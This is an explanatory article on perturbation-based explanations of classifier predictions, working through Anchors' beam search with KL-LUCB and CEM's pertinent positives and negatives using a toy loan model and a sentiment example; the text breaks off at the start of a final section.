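# Perturbation-based explanations of model predictions: Anchors, the Contrastive Explanations Method and the search for minimal sufficient features

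## What does it mean for part of an input to be enough?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or a breed for a photograph of a dog. The input consists of features, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the regions of an image. Many modern classifiers are too complicated for anyone to trace how they get from input to label, so researchers often settle for explaining why one particular input got its label. Perturbation-based methods do this by changing some features, running the model on the altered input (one such run is a query) and checking whether the label stays the same. Anchors and the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), both from 2018, are perturbation-based methods that report a small set of features meant to be enough to keep the label.

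The more familiar explanations give every feature a weight. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input and reports the coefficients. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. A sufficient set is an unweighted group of features that, if kept as they are, preserve the label whatever happens to the rest. The difference matters when someone applies an explanation to a new input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which is right for that sentence but wrong for one that contains "not good". A reader is less likely to make that mistake with the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive", because it clearly doesn't apply to the second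 sentence.

### A loan model with three features

A toy model makes the definitions concrete. A bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has steady income ($I$) and also has savings ($S$) or a guarantor ($G$) or both:

$$f = I \wedge (S \vee G).$$

The applicant has all three, and the model approves.

Suppose we keep a set $A$ of features at the applicant's values and fill in the others with any values. Each resulting full input is a completion. Keeping only income gives four completions, since savings and guarantor can each be present or absent. The model approves three of them but refuses the one with neither savings nor a guarantor, so income is not enough. Income and savings together are enough, because the model approves both completions, with and without a guarantor.

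Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write this condition in a compact form. Let $x$ be the original input, $z$ any other input, and $(x_A; z_{\bar{A}})$ the completion that takes the features in $A$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. Then $A$ is a sufficient set if

$$f(x_A; z_{\bar{A}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The whole input always passes this test, and a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Sufficiency alone is therefore easy to achieve, and an explanation is informative only if it is also small. A sufficient set is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than a minimum one. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that the two are easy to confuse.

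In the loan model the minimal sufficient sets are $\{I,S\}$ and $\{I,G\}$. Both have two features, so both are also minimum. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an example in which some minimal sets are not minimum. Its toy admissions classifier uses four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and good grades. For a student with all four, there are three minimal sufficient sets: work experience and good grades; work experience, first-time application and entrance exam; and first-time application, entrance exam and good grades. Only the pair is minimum, but both triples are minimal because removing any feature from them leaves a set that is no longer sufficient.

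### More than one right answer

The loan applicant has two equally good explanations, and nothing in the definition favours either. A bank that reports "income and savings" is telling the truth, but leaves out that income and the guarantor would also have been enough. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) restrict the word "because". They say a decision is made because of a property only when that property is the sole minimal sufficient set. When there are several such sets, they join them with "or" and call the result the complete reason. For the loan applicant, the complete reason is $I \wedge (S \vee G)$, which is the entire model.

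A single prediction can have many minimal sufficient sets. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a US congressman's party from 16 key votes, then computed every minimal sufficient set for its prediction about one Republican and found 30. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), the number can grow exponentially with the number of features even when the model is a single decision tree. A method that prints only one set doesn't show the reader the others it could have printed.

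The voting example also shows that minimal sufficient sets can be too large to keep in mind easily. The shortest of the congressman's 30 sets contains nine of his 16 votes, and no minimal sufficient set for any decision this classifier can make has fewer than nine. The sets are this large because the prediction must hold "for every $z$", so a single unusual completion that changes it is enough to rule out a set, even if the prediction holds for all the others.

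### Enough most of the time

The usual remedy is to ask for most completions instead of all of them. That requires a way of counting, and hence a perturbation distribution $D$: a rule for drawing the values of the features that the explanation does not keep. The precision of $A$ is the share of completions, drawn in this way, for which the model gives the original prediction:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[f(z) = f(x) \;\big|\; z_A = x_A\big].$$

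$A$ is a probabilistic sufficient set at threshold $\tau$ if $\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau$. When every combination of values has nonzero probability, setting $\tau = 1$ is equivalent to the exact definition.

Coverage measures how far an explanation reaches. Read $A$ as a rule, "if these features have these values, predict approval". Its coverage is the share of inputs from $D$ to which the rule applies:

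$$\text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[z_A = x_A\big].$$

(In a table with numeric columns a rule may also fix a range, such as a credit score of at most 649, in place of an exact value. The definitions carry over.)

Suppose each feature in the loan model is present half the time, independently of the others. All eight possible rules then fit in a small table.

| Features kept | Completions that end in approval | Precision | Coverage |
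|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| $I$ | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $S$ | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $G$ | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $I, S$ | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $I, G$ | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $S, G$ | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $I, S, G$ | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

At a threshold of 0.7, income alone is enough, and the rule applies to half of all applicants. At 0.95, the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use, it isn't, and the best rules apply to only a quarter of applicants. Precision can't be the only goal. A rule that copies the whole input, as in the last row, is always perfectly precise but useless, because it applies to almost nothing else.

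These numbers depend on both the model and the distribution. If 90 percent of applicants had savings and 90 percent had a guarantor, income alone would have a precision of 0.99 and would clear the higher threshold, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed. The choice of distribution for the missing values therefore matters, and a separate literature examines it.

For a real classifier nobody can list all the completions, so precision has to be estimated from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues build this uncertainty into their definition. An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and satisfies

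$$P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error, 0.05 in their experiments. Among the anchors for an input they prefer the one with the largest coverage. In the table $\{I,S\}$ and $\{I,G\}$ tie. If savings were more common than guarantors, $\{I,S\}$ would win, on grounds that have nothing to do with this applicant.

The precision column also allows a direct comparison with SHAP. If each set's value is its precision, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the features might become known. This gives 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for savings and the guarantor, which add up to 5/8, the difference in precision between the first and last rows of the table. These values correctly rank income first, but a reader who saw only them would have a hard time guessing that income isn't enough on its own,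 or that savings and a guarantor can substitute for each other.

The two kinds of explanation can disagree outright. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two binary features and a numeric output. When the first feature is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second is. When the first feature is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. For the input where both features are 1, the first feature alone is a sufficient set, and the second is irrelevant. Yet SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 1/4. The first feature scores 0 because learning its value raises the expected output by 1/4 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if the second is known, and these two effects cancel. The example was constructed, so it doesn't show how often this happens with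 trained models. But it does show that a score for average influence and a test of sufficiency measure different things, so nobody should treat the score as a substitute for the test.

### What would have to change

The applicant might ask the opposite question: what would have made the bank refuse? A contrast set is a set $C$ of features that can change the prediction if their values change:

$$f(z_C; x_{\bar{C}}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for some } z.$$

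Losing income alone leads to a refusal, so $\{I\}$ is a contrast set. Losing only the savings or only the guarantor does not change the decision, but losing both leads to a refusal. The minimal contrast sets are therefore $\{I\}$ and $\{S,G\}$.

This definition uses "some" where sufficiency used "every", so some change to the features in a contrast set flips the label, but other changes to them may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that outputs yes when $Z$ is true and $X$ and $Y$ agree. If all three start out true, flipping either $X$ or $Y$ alone changes the output to no, but flipping both leaves it at yes.

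In the loan model, each of the sufficient sets $\{I,S\}$ and $\{I,G\}$ shares a feature with each of the contrast sets $\{I\}$ and $\{S,G\}$. The same is true of sufficient sets and contrast sets in any model. Suppose a sufficient set $A$ and a contrast set $C$ had no feature in common. Some change confined to $C$ would flip the label while leaving all of $A$ in place, so $A$ would not be sufficient.

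Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove the stronger result that each list determines the other. A hitting set of a list is a set that contains at least one member of every set on the list. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrast sets, and vice versa. To hit both contrast sets, $\{I\}$ and $\{S,G\}$, one must take $I$ and either $S$ or $G$, which gives the sufficient sets $\{I,S\}$ and $\{I,G\}$. To hit both of those, one can take $I$ alone or $S$ and $G$ together, which gives the contrast sets again. The theorem rests on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrast sets and then computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a minimum sufficient set directly.

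The guarantee of overlap holds only for exact sufficiency. At a threshold of 0.7, the rule $\{I\}$ qualifies as a probabilistic sufficient set, but it shares nothing with the contrast set $\{S,G\}$. An applicant who loses both savings and guarantor still satisfies the rule, but the bank turns that applicant down. Any rule with a precision below 1 covers at least one input that gets a different prediction, and the precision alone doesn't identify which.

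### Where the idea came from

Anchors grew out of a short paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which proposed to explain a prediction by finding the part of the input that, once fixed, makes the rest stop mattering. The paper called this prediction invariance. Its system, aLIME, looked for the shortest rule with a precision of at least $1-\epsilon$. For a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, one such rule was that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model predicts that they earn $50,000 or less.

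In simulations on the census data and on hospital readmissions, aLIME's rules were more precise than ordinary LIME at any given level of coverage. Two rules covered 65 percent of the input space for one dataset and 81 percent for the other. "Nothing Else Matters" also points out that both datasets are tabular and that the model behaves simply over much of the input space, which suits this kind of method. The 2018 paper kept the definition of precision but redesigned the search and aimed for the largest coverage instead of the shortest rule.

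The exact version of this idea comes from logic. A few months after Anchors, Shih and colleagues applied the prime implicant, a concept from the theory of Boolean functions, to the decisions of a classifier. A prime implicant is a condition that guarantees a formula is true, but no longer does so if any part of the condition is removed. They described an anchor as a "probabilistic extension" of their notion. They also noted that a measure related to precision dates from 2010, when Darwiche and Choi defined the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same once the remaining features were observed. Darwiche and Hirth later renamed the exact notion "sufficient reason", and Ignatiev and colleagues call it an "abductive explanation". All of these terms refer to minimal sufficient sets. By this standard, Anchors is an approximation, and Darwiche and Hirth classify it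 as one, along with LIME.

CEM takes its terms from medicine and criminology. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) notes that doctors justify a diagnosis by the symptoms a patient has and also by those the patient lacks, such as chills. CEM likewise looks for a pertinent positive, a small part of the input that yields the original class by itself, and a pertinent negative, a small addition that would change the class and so must stay absent. A pertinent positive resembles a sufficient set, and a pertinent negative resembles a contrast set. But CEM represents absence by a single baseline value for each feature, so it tests a pertinent positive on only one completion of the input, whereas an anchor's precision is an average over many.

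## How does Anchors find a rule?

Ribeiro and colleagues combine the definition of an anchor and the preference for high coverage into one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{A}\ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible rules, so a five-word sentence has 32 and a thirty-word sentence has more than a billion. There are usually too many to check, because estimating the precision of even one rule takes many queries. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time and uses a sampling method called KL-LUCB to decide how many queries each candidate gets.

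### One condition at a time

The simplest version of the search holds a single rule. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, tries each possible extra condition, keeps the one that gives the highest precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough. This greedy search pays no attention to coverage, although short rules tend to have high coverage anyway. It also can't undo a bad choice. For these two reasons Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which carries up to $B$ rules along at once:

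1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Extend each current rule by every condition that holds for the input and isn't yet in the rule. Drop any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Query the model on completions of the remaining candidates until it is reasonably clear which $B$ are the most precise. Discard the others.
4. Check the $B$ survivors. If the lower confidence bound on a rule's precision is above $\tau$, the rule is an anchor. Store it if it has more coverage than the best anchor so far.
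5. Return to step 2. When no extensions are left, output the stored anchor.

Step 2 never discards a better answer, because adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage. In step 4, the evidence is inconclusive when a rule's lower bound is below $\tau$ and its upper bound is above it. The algorithm then draws more completions for that rule until one bound crosses $\tau$.

Besides $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the paper's experiments use $B = 10$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error in precision that step 3 allows when ranking candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these as reasonable values and left a sensitivity analysis for future work.

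### Where the queries go

Giving every candidate rule the same number of queries would be wasteful. A few dozen queries will separate a rule with a precision of 0.9 from one with a precision of 0.3, but separating 0.65 from 0.60 takes hundreds. Statisticians call this kind of problem a "multi-armed bandit", after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In Anchors, each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling an arm means drawing one completion that satisfies the rule, querying the model, and scoring 1 if the label is the original one and 0 if it isn't. The arm's average score is the rule's precision. The aim is to identify the best arm in as few pulls as possible, whatever the scores along the way.

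KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, analysed, keeps a confidence interval for each arm. Suppose an arm has had $N$ pulls and a share $\hat p$ of them scored 1. The interval contains every value $q$ that is still compatible with this record, and the measure of compatibility is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no distributions:

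$$d(\hat p, q) = \hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero when $q = \hat p$ and grows as $q$ moves away. The lower bound $L$ and upper bound $U$ are the smallest and largest $q$ for which

$$N \, d(\hat p, q) \le \beta.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which $\beta$ grows with the logarithms of the number of arms, the number of pulls so far and $1/\delta$.

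Hoeffding's inequality gives a more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm \sqrt{\beta/2N}$. Its width is the same for every $\hat p$, even though an arm's results vary very little when its precision is near 1. Anchors has to estimate the precision of exactly such arms with confidence. For a rule with an observed precision of 0.98 and $\beta = 5$, pushing the lower bound above 0.95 takes about 410 completions with the KL interval and about 2,800 with the Hoeffding interval. The two intervals are almost the same when the precision is near one half.

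At each step KL-LUCB pulls only two arms: the one with the highest observed average, and the one among the rest with the highest upper bound, which is its strongest rival. It stops when

$$U_{\text{rival}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \varepsilon.$$

This test uses only two numbers, so pulling any other arm would bring the search no closer to stopping. If the rival's upper bound drops below that of a third arm, the third arm becomes the rival and gets the next pull. An alternative strategy, "racing", samples all surviving arms equally and eliminates the losers as it goes. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two strategies and found strong evidence in favour of choosing the arms adaptively.

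A beam search needs the best $B$ arms, not just the best one. Ribeiro and colleagues omit the details of this variant, but they are in the source code of Alibi, an open-source explanation library from the company Seldon. The code splits the arms into the current top $B$ and the rest, then samples the arm with the lowest lower bound in the top group and the arm with the highest upper bound outside it.

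### "This movie is not bad", by hand

A sentiment classifier labels this sentence as positive. Each available condition requires one of its five words to be present. The perturbation distribution replaces words that the rule doesn't keep with other words of the same part of speech. All the counts below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, $\beta$ stays at 5 (the real value would be larger and rise slowly), and the beam holds two rules.

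In the first round there are five candidates. Suppose KL-LUCB stops with these counts:

| Word kept | Positive completions | Observed precision | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 66 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| not | 150 of 250 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 125 of 250 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| this | 28 of 70 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| bad | 9 of 30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

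"Not" and "is" took most of the queries because they rank just above and just below the cutoff. The upper bound for "is" is 0.599 and the lower bound for "not" is 0.500, so the gap is 0.099, just within the tolerance of 0.1. It took only 30 queries to rule out "bad". The beam keeps {movie} and {not}. Neither is an anchor, because even their upper bounds are far below 0.95.

"Not" and "bad" do poorly on their own here because the positive meaning depends on both words. If "bad" is fixed and "not" can change, many of the resulting sentences are plainly negative. If only "not" is fixed, the adjective after it may well be a word of praise, which makes the sentence negative too.

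Each of the two surviving rules has four extensions, and {movie, not} is an extension of both, so the second round has seven candidates. Suppose {not, bad} gives 98 positive completions out of 100 and {movie, not} comes next with 70. The beam keeps both. The lower bound for {not, bad} is only 0.90, so the algorithm continues sampling it. After 490 positive completions out of 500, the lower bound reaches 0.953, so {not, bad} is an anchor.

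The search continues, because another rule might have more coverage. If the perturbation distribution keeps each word half the time, every pair of words has a coverage of 1/4 and every triple has a coverage of 1/8. The extensions in round three are all triples, so step 2 drops them, and the algorithm outputs "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive".

A greedy search does worse on the same numbers. It keeps only {movie} after the first round, moves on to {movie, not}, and reaches the threshold with {movie, not, bad}. That rule is precise enough, but it has half the coverage of {not, bad} and includes an unnecessary word. The search estimated every precision correctly but missed {not, bad} because the best pair doesn't include "movie", the best single word.

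With the paper's setting of $B = 10$, the beam never has to discard a rule for low precision in a five-word sentence, because there are only five rules with one word, ten with two, ten with three and five with four. But in a hundred-word review, "not" would have to rank among the top ten single words to survive the first round.

### What the guarantee covers

Let $A^*$ be the candidate with the highest true precision in some round of the greedy search. KL-LUCB guarantees that the rule $A$ it selects satisfies

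$$P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge \text{prec}(A^*) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Similarly, for a beam, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the least precise rule that the search keeps is within $\varepsilon$ of the least precise rule in the true top $B$. Each guarantee covers a single round. Over $r$ rounds, the bound on the chance of at least one bad selection rises to $r\delta$, which is 25 percent for five rounds at the paper's value of $\delta$.

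With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a greedy search may also pick a candidate with a true precision of 0.91 over one with 0.99 without violating the guarantee. Only the candidate with 0.99 is an anchor at the 0.95 threshold, so after picking the other, the search would go on to add unnecessary conditions. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this risk but requires more queries. If two candidates both have a precision of about one half, each needs roughly 1,000 completions before KL-LUCB can stop at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, and about four times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

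These statements don't address the rule's length or coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that beam search is more likely than greedy search to return a rule with high coverage. The rule may therefore be longer than necessary, as in the greedy run above, and the beam may have discarded a rule with higher coverage early on. In the previous section's terms, an anchor is a probabilistic sufficient set, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that it is minimal, let alone minimum. The precision claim holds only for the chosen perturbation distribution.

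The implementation matters too. In Seldon's *anchor base* module the beam width defaults to 1, so anyone who runs Alibi without changing that setting gets the greedy search that Ribeiro and colleagues decided against for their own experiments. (The letters can also mislead: Alibi's documentation uses "tau" for the tolerance that the paper calls $\varepsilon$, and "threshold" for the paper's $\tau$.)

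Ribeiro and colleagues note that the search always ends, because the rule that fixes the entire input has a precision of 1. That precision is no longer guaranteed when a rule fixes ranges instead of exact values. Alibi sorts numeric columns into bins, and two inputs in the same bin on every column can still get different labels, so even the longest rule may fall short of the precision threshold. According to Alibi's documentation, the library then returns the best rule it has, even though that rule is not an anchor, so users should check the reported precision before relying on it. The search can also return an empty rule with a coverage of 1 if the model gives the same label to nearly every completion. This can happen with very imbalanced datasets.

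### Why some rules are so long

Some anchors are too specific to be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The person is a married white man from the United States, between 28 and 37 years old, with a high-school education and a blue-collar job in the private sector. The model predicts the higher income, but with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor sets conditions on nine of the twelve features: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. Only the type of employer, capital gains and working hours can vary.

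Rules are longer for inputs close to the model's decision boundary because almost any change can push such an input across, so a short rule leaves too many completions with the other label and its precision is low. Suppose each free feature flips the label with probability $q$, independently of the others, and no flip cancels another. With $k$ free features the precision is $(1-q)^k$. At $q = 0.01$ a rule can leave five features free and stay above 0.95. At $q = 0.1$ a single free feature lowers the precision to 0.90, so the rule has to fix every feature to stay above 0.95.

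Such a rule is correct, but it applies to hardly anyone else and shows little about the model except that the person was a borderline case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable here because its weights at least indicate the direction in which each feature pushes the prediction, though readers may still apply the weights where they don't hold. The researchers expect the same problem with predictions of very rare classes.

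### Which words does Anchors pick?

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model so simple that we already know which features matter. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) did this for Anchors through mathematical analysis, using text classifiers with two possible labels. They had to simplify the algorithm, so their version examines every possible rule instead of using a beam and KL-LUCB. It selects the shortest rules that reach the precision threshold, then picks the most precise of those. Like the standard code, it minimises length because coverage takes a lot of computation. The classifier reads a document through TF-IDF, a common representation that counts each word and gives rare words more weight. The perturbation distribution replaces words with a placeholder that the classifier has never seen, which for a TF-IDF model is the same as deleting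 them. Each occurrence of a word outside the rule is replaced with probability one half, independently of the others.

The standard code uses the placeholder by default, but the 2018 paper describes a distribution that substitutes similar words. Lopardo and colleagues report that their findings also hold when a language model fills in the replacements.

Under these assumptions, a word that doesn't affect the classifier's output never appears in the rule. Removing such a word would shorten the rule without changing its precision, so a rule that contains it can't be the shortest. The standard code estimates precision from samples and uses an approximate search, so irrelevant words sometimes appear in its rules.

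Anchors can leave a word out of its explanation because the review repeats it, even though the classifier still needs that word. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!" the anchor is correctly {very, good}. If the review contains "very" several times and "good" once, a rule that keeps only "good" fails only when every "very" is removed. With four occurrences the chance of that is 1/16, so the precision of {good} is 0.9375, below the 0.95 threshold. With five occurrences the chance is 1/32 and the precision is about 0.969, so {good} meets the threshold and Anchors chooses it because it is shorter. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the standard code 100 times on each version of such a review, "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor once the review contained it five times, as they had predicted.

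Someone who reads {good} as a general rule will make wrong predictions about every review that has "good" but not "very". The perturbation distribution causes this error because it deletes each occurrence of a word separately and so rarely removes a frequent word altogether. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together. The search is not the cause, since {good} does have high precision around that particular review.

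For linear classifiers the results are more favourable. Such a classifier adds up a score and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Let $s_j$ be the amount that one occurrence of word $j$ adds: its coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF rarity weight. Let $m_j$ be the number of times the word occurs in the document, $a_j$ the number of those occurrences that the rule keeps, and $\lambda_0$ a constant. Under random deletion, the score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where

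$$\mu = \lambda_0 + \tfrac12 \sum_j s_j (m_j + a_j), \qquad \sigma^2 = \tfrac14 \sum_j s_j^2 (m_j - a_j).$$

If the document has many distinct words, the score is approximately normal, and the precision is close to $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Keeping one more occurrence of a word with positive $s_j$ raises the mean by $s_j/2$ and reduces the variance. Both effects are largest for the word with the largest $s_j$, so the best rule of any given length takes words in descending order of $s_j$. The shortest anchor is the first of these rules whose precision reaches the threshold, and it includes no words that count against the prediction. The proof assumes that $\lambda_0$ isn't too negative, and the normal approximation covers only rules that keep at most half the document.

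To test this against the standard code, Lopardo and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on three sets of reviews. They ran Anchors ten times on each document that the model labelled positive, then compared the anchor with the same number of words, chosen for having the highest $s_j$. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Two lists of three words that share two of them score 0.5. They repeated the test on neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, replacing each coefficient with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that word's input. Each cell gives the average over all the documents, followed by the average over those to which the model gave a probability below 0.75.

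| Model | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.59 |
| 3 layers | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.68 |
| 10 layers | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.81 |
| 20 layers | 0.73 / no figure | 0.60 / no figure | 0.63 / 0.74 |

The results for logistic regression support the theory for uncertain predictions, but over all documents the agreement on Yelp and IMDB is only about a third. Lopardo and colleagues, who take the results as confirmation, attribute the gap to the number of anchors available. When the model is very confident, one has to delete a lot of words to change its prediction, so many short rules pass the threshold. The standard code picks among them more or less at random, whereas their theoretical version would take the most precise of the shortest rules. In a follow-up, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*,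 Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) state that the official implementation isn't designed to output the best anchor.

Anchors gives a borderline input a long rule because few rules qualify, while a confident prediction gets a short one. Which short rule it gets can depend on chance, so another run may highlight different words. Checking whether a particular word matters to the model therefore takes several runs, since a single rule may leave the word out by chance.

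There is no proof for the neural networks. The evidence is the observed overlap and the argument that a network behaves almost linearly close to a given input. If the pattern holds more widely, ranking words by their derivatives would give a similar explanation faster and without the randomness. But it would require access to the model's internals, whereas Anchors needs only the model's outputs.

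## How does CEM find what must be present and absent?

CEM was designed for neural networks and, unlike Anchors, uses the model's gradient as well as its outputs. The gradient is the rate at which the output scores would change if each input value changed slightly. CEM uses it to adjust every pixel of an image a little at a time, until either the label changes or very little of the image is left and the label stays the same.

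The baseline value is zero. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a zero pixel is black background and any brighter pixel is part of a pen stroke. *Explanations based on the Missing* gives the example of a 3. Its pertinent positive consists of strokes that the network still labels 3 when everything else is black. Its pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5.

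### Two objectives

Let $x_0$ be the input, $t_0$ its label and $\text{Pred}(x)_i$ the network's score for class $i$. To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\, f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term rewards a change of label. It contains a hinge loss,

$$f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) = \max\Big\{\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)_{t_0} - \max_{i\neq t_0}\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)_i,\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

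which is the original class's lead over its strongest rival, with a floor at $-\kappa$. If the network scores the image 8 for "3" and 6 for "5", the loss is 2. It falls to 0 when the two classes tie and becomes negative once "5" is ahead. With $\kappa = 0$ there is nothing to gain beyond the tie, so from then on only the other terms matter. With $\kappa = 2$ the loss keeps falling until "5" leads by 2. The weight $c$ sets how much the change of label counts against everything else.

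The second and third terms keep the change small. The L1 penalty $\|\delta\|_1$ sums the absolute values of the changes and tends to make most of them exactly zero, so only a few pixels change. The L2 penalty $\|\delta\|_2^2$ sums the squared changes and discourages a large change to any one pixel.

A small change that flips the label may not mean anything to a person. People who attack neural networks solve nearly the same problem, and their altered images often look like the original with a little noise. The last term discourages such changes by using an autoencoder (AE), a network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds inputs well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so the rebuilding error is a rough measure of how unrealistic an image is. When no accurate autoencoder is available, CEM drops the term by setting $\gamma = 0$.

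The objective for a pertinent positive has the same shape, but $\delta$ now stands for the part of the image that remains, and the network sees $\delta$ alone:

$$c\, f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|\delta-\text{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2,$$

$$f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) = \max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t_0}\text{Pred}(\delta)_i - \text{Pred}(\delta)_{t_0},\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

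The two classes have swapped places in the loss, so it is low when the original class wins.

The search for a pertinent negative can only brighten pixels, and the search for a pertinent positive can only dim or delete them, whereas an adversarial attack can brighten and darken pixels at once. Because deletion can be partial, a stroke may remain at half its brightness, so a pertinent positive is not quite a set of features kept at their original values.

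Because pertinent negatives only add features, CEM never reports that losing a feature would change the label. The loan applicant with steady income, savings and a guarantor has nothing left to add and so has no pertinent negative, although losing the income alone would lead to a refusal. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates explanations about present characteristics whose absence would change the outcome from those about absent characteristics whose presence would change it, which are the only kind CEM covers. It shows that the two kinds satisfy different axioms.

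### Step, shrink, project

An L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. CEM therefore uses projected FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". For a pertinent negative it starts from $\delta = 0$ and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of every term except the L1 penalty, and take a small step downhill.
2. Move each entry of the result towards zero by $\beta$. An entry that is already within $\beta$ of zero becomes zero.
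3. Replace any value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed one. For a pertinent negative, negative entries become zero.
4. Go a little further in the direction of the latest change, project again, and take the next step from there.

In symbols, with $S_\beta$ for the shrinking, $\Pi$ for the projection, $\alpha_k$ for the step size and $g$ for the objective without its L1 term,

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big\{S_\beta\big(y^{(k)}-\alpha_k\nabla g(y^{(k)})\big)\big\}, \qquad y^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big\{\delta^{(k+1)}+\tfrac{k}{k+3}\big(\delta^{(k+1)}-\delta^{(k)}\big)\Big\}.$$

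If $\beta = 0.1$, as in the 2018 experiments, and the gradient step leaves three pixels at 0.25, 0.07 and −0.30, shrinking changes them to 0.15, 0 and −0.20. Projection then sets the last value to 0, so only the first pixel remains in the explanation.

CEM runs this search for nine values of $c$, with 1,000 steps each. If a run never achieves the required label, the next run uses a $c$ ten times as large. CEM then returns the step with the smallest penalty among those that achieved the label. In descriptions of CEM, "minimal" refers to the aim of this search. The solver is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, because a neural network's scores can rise and fall in complicated ways.

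### One completion or many

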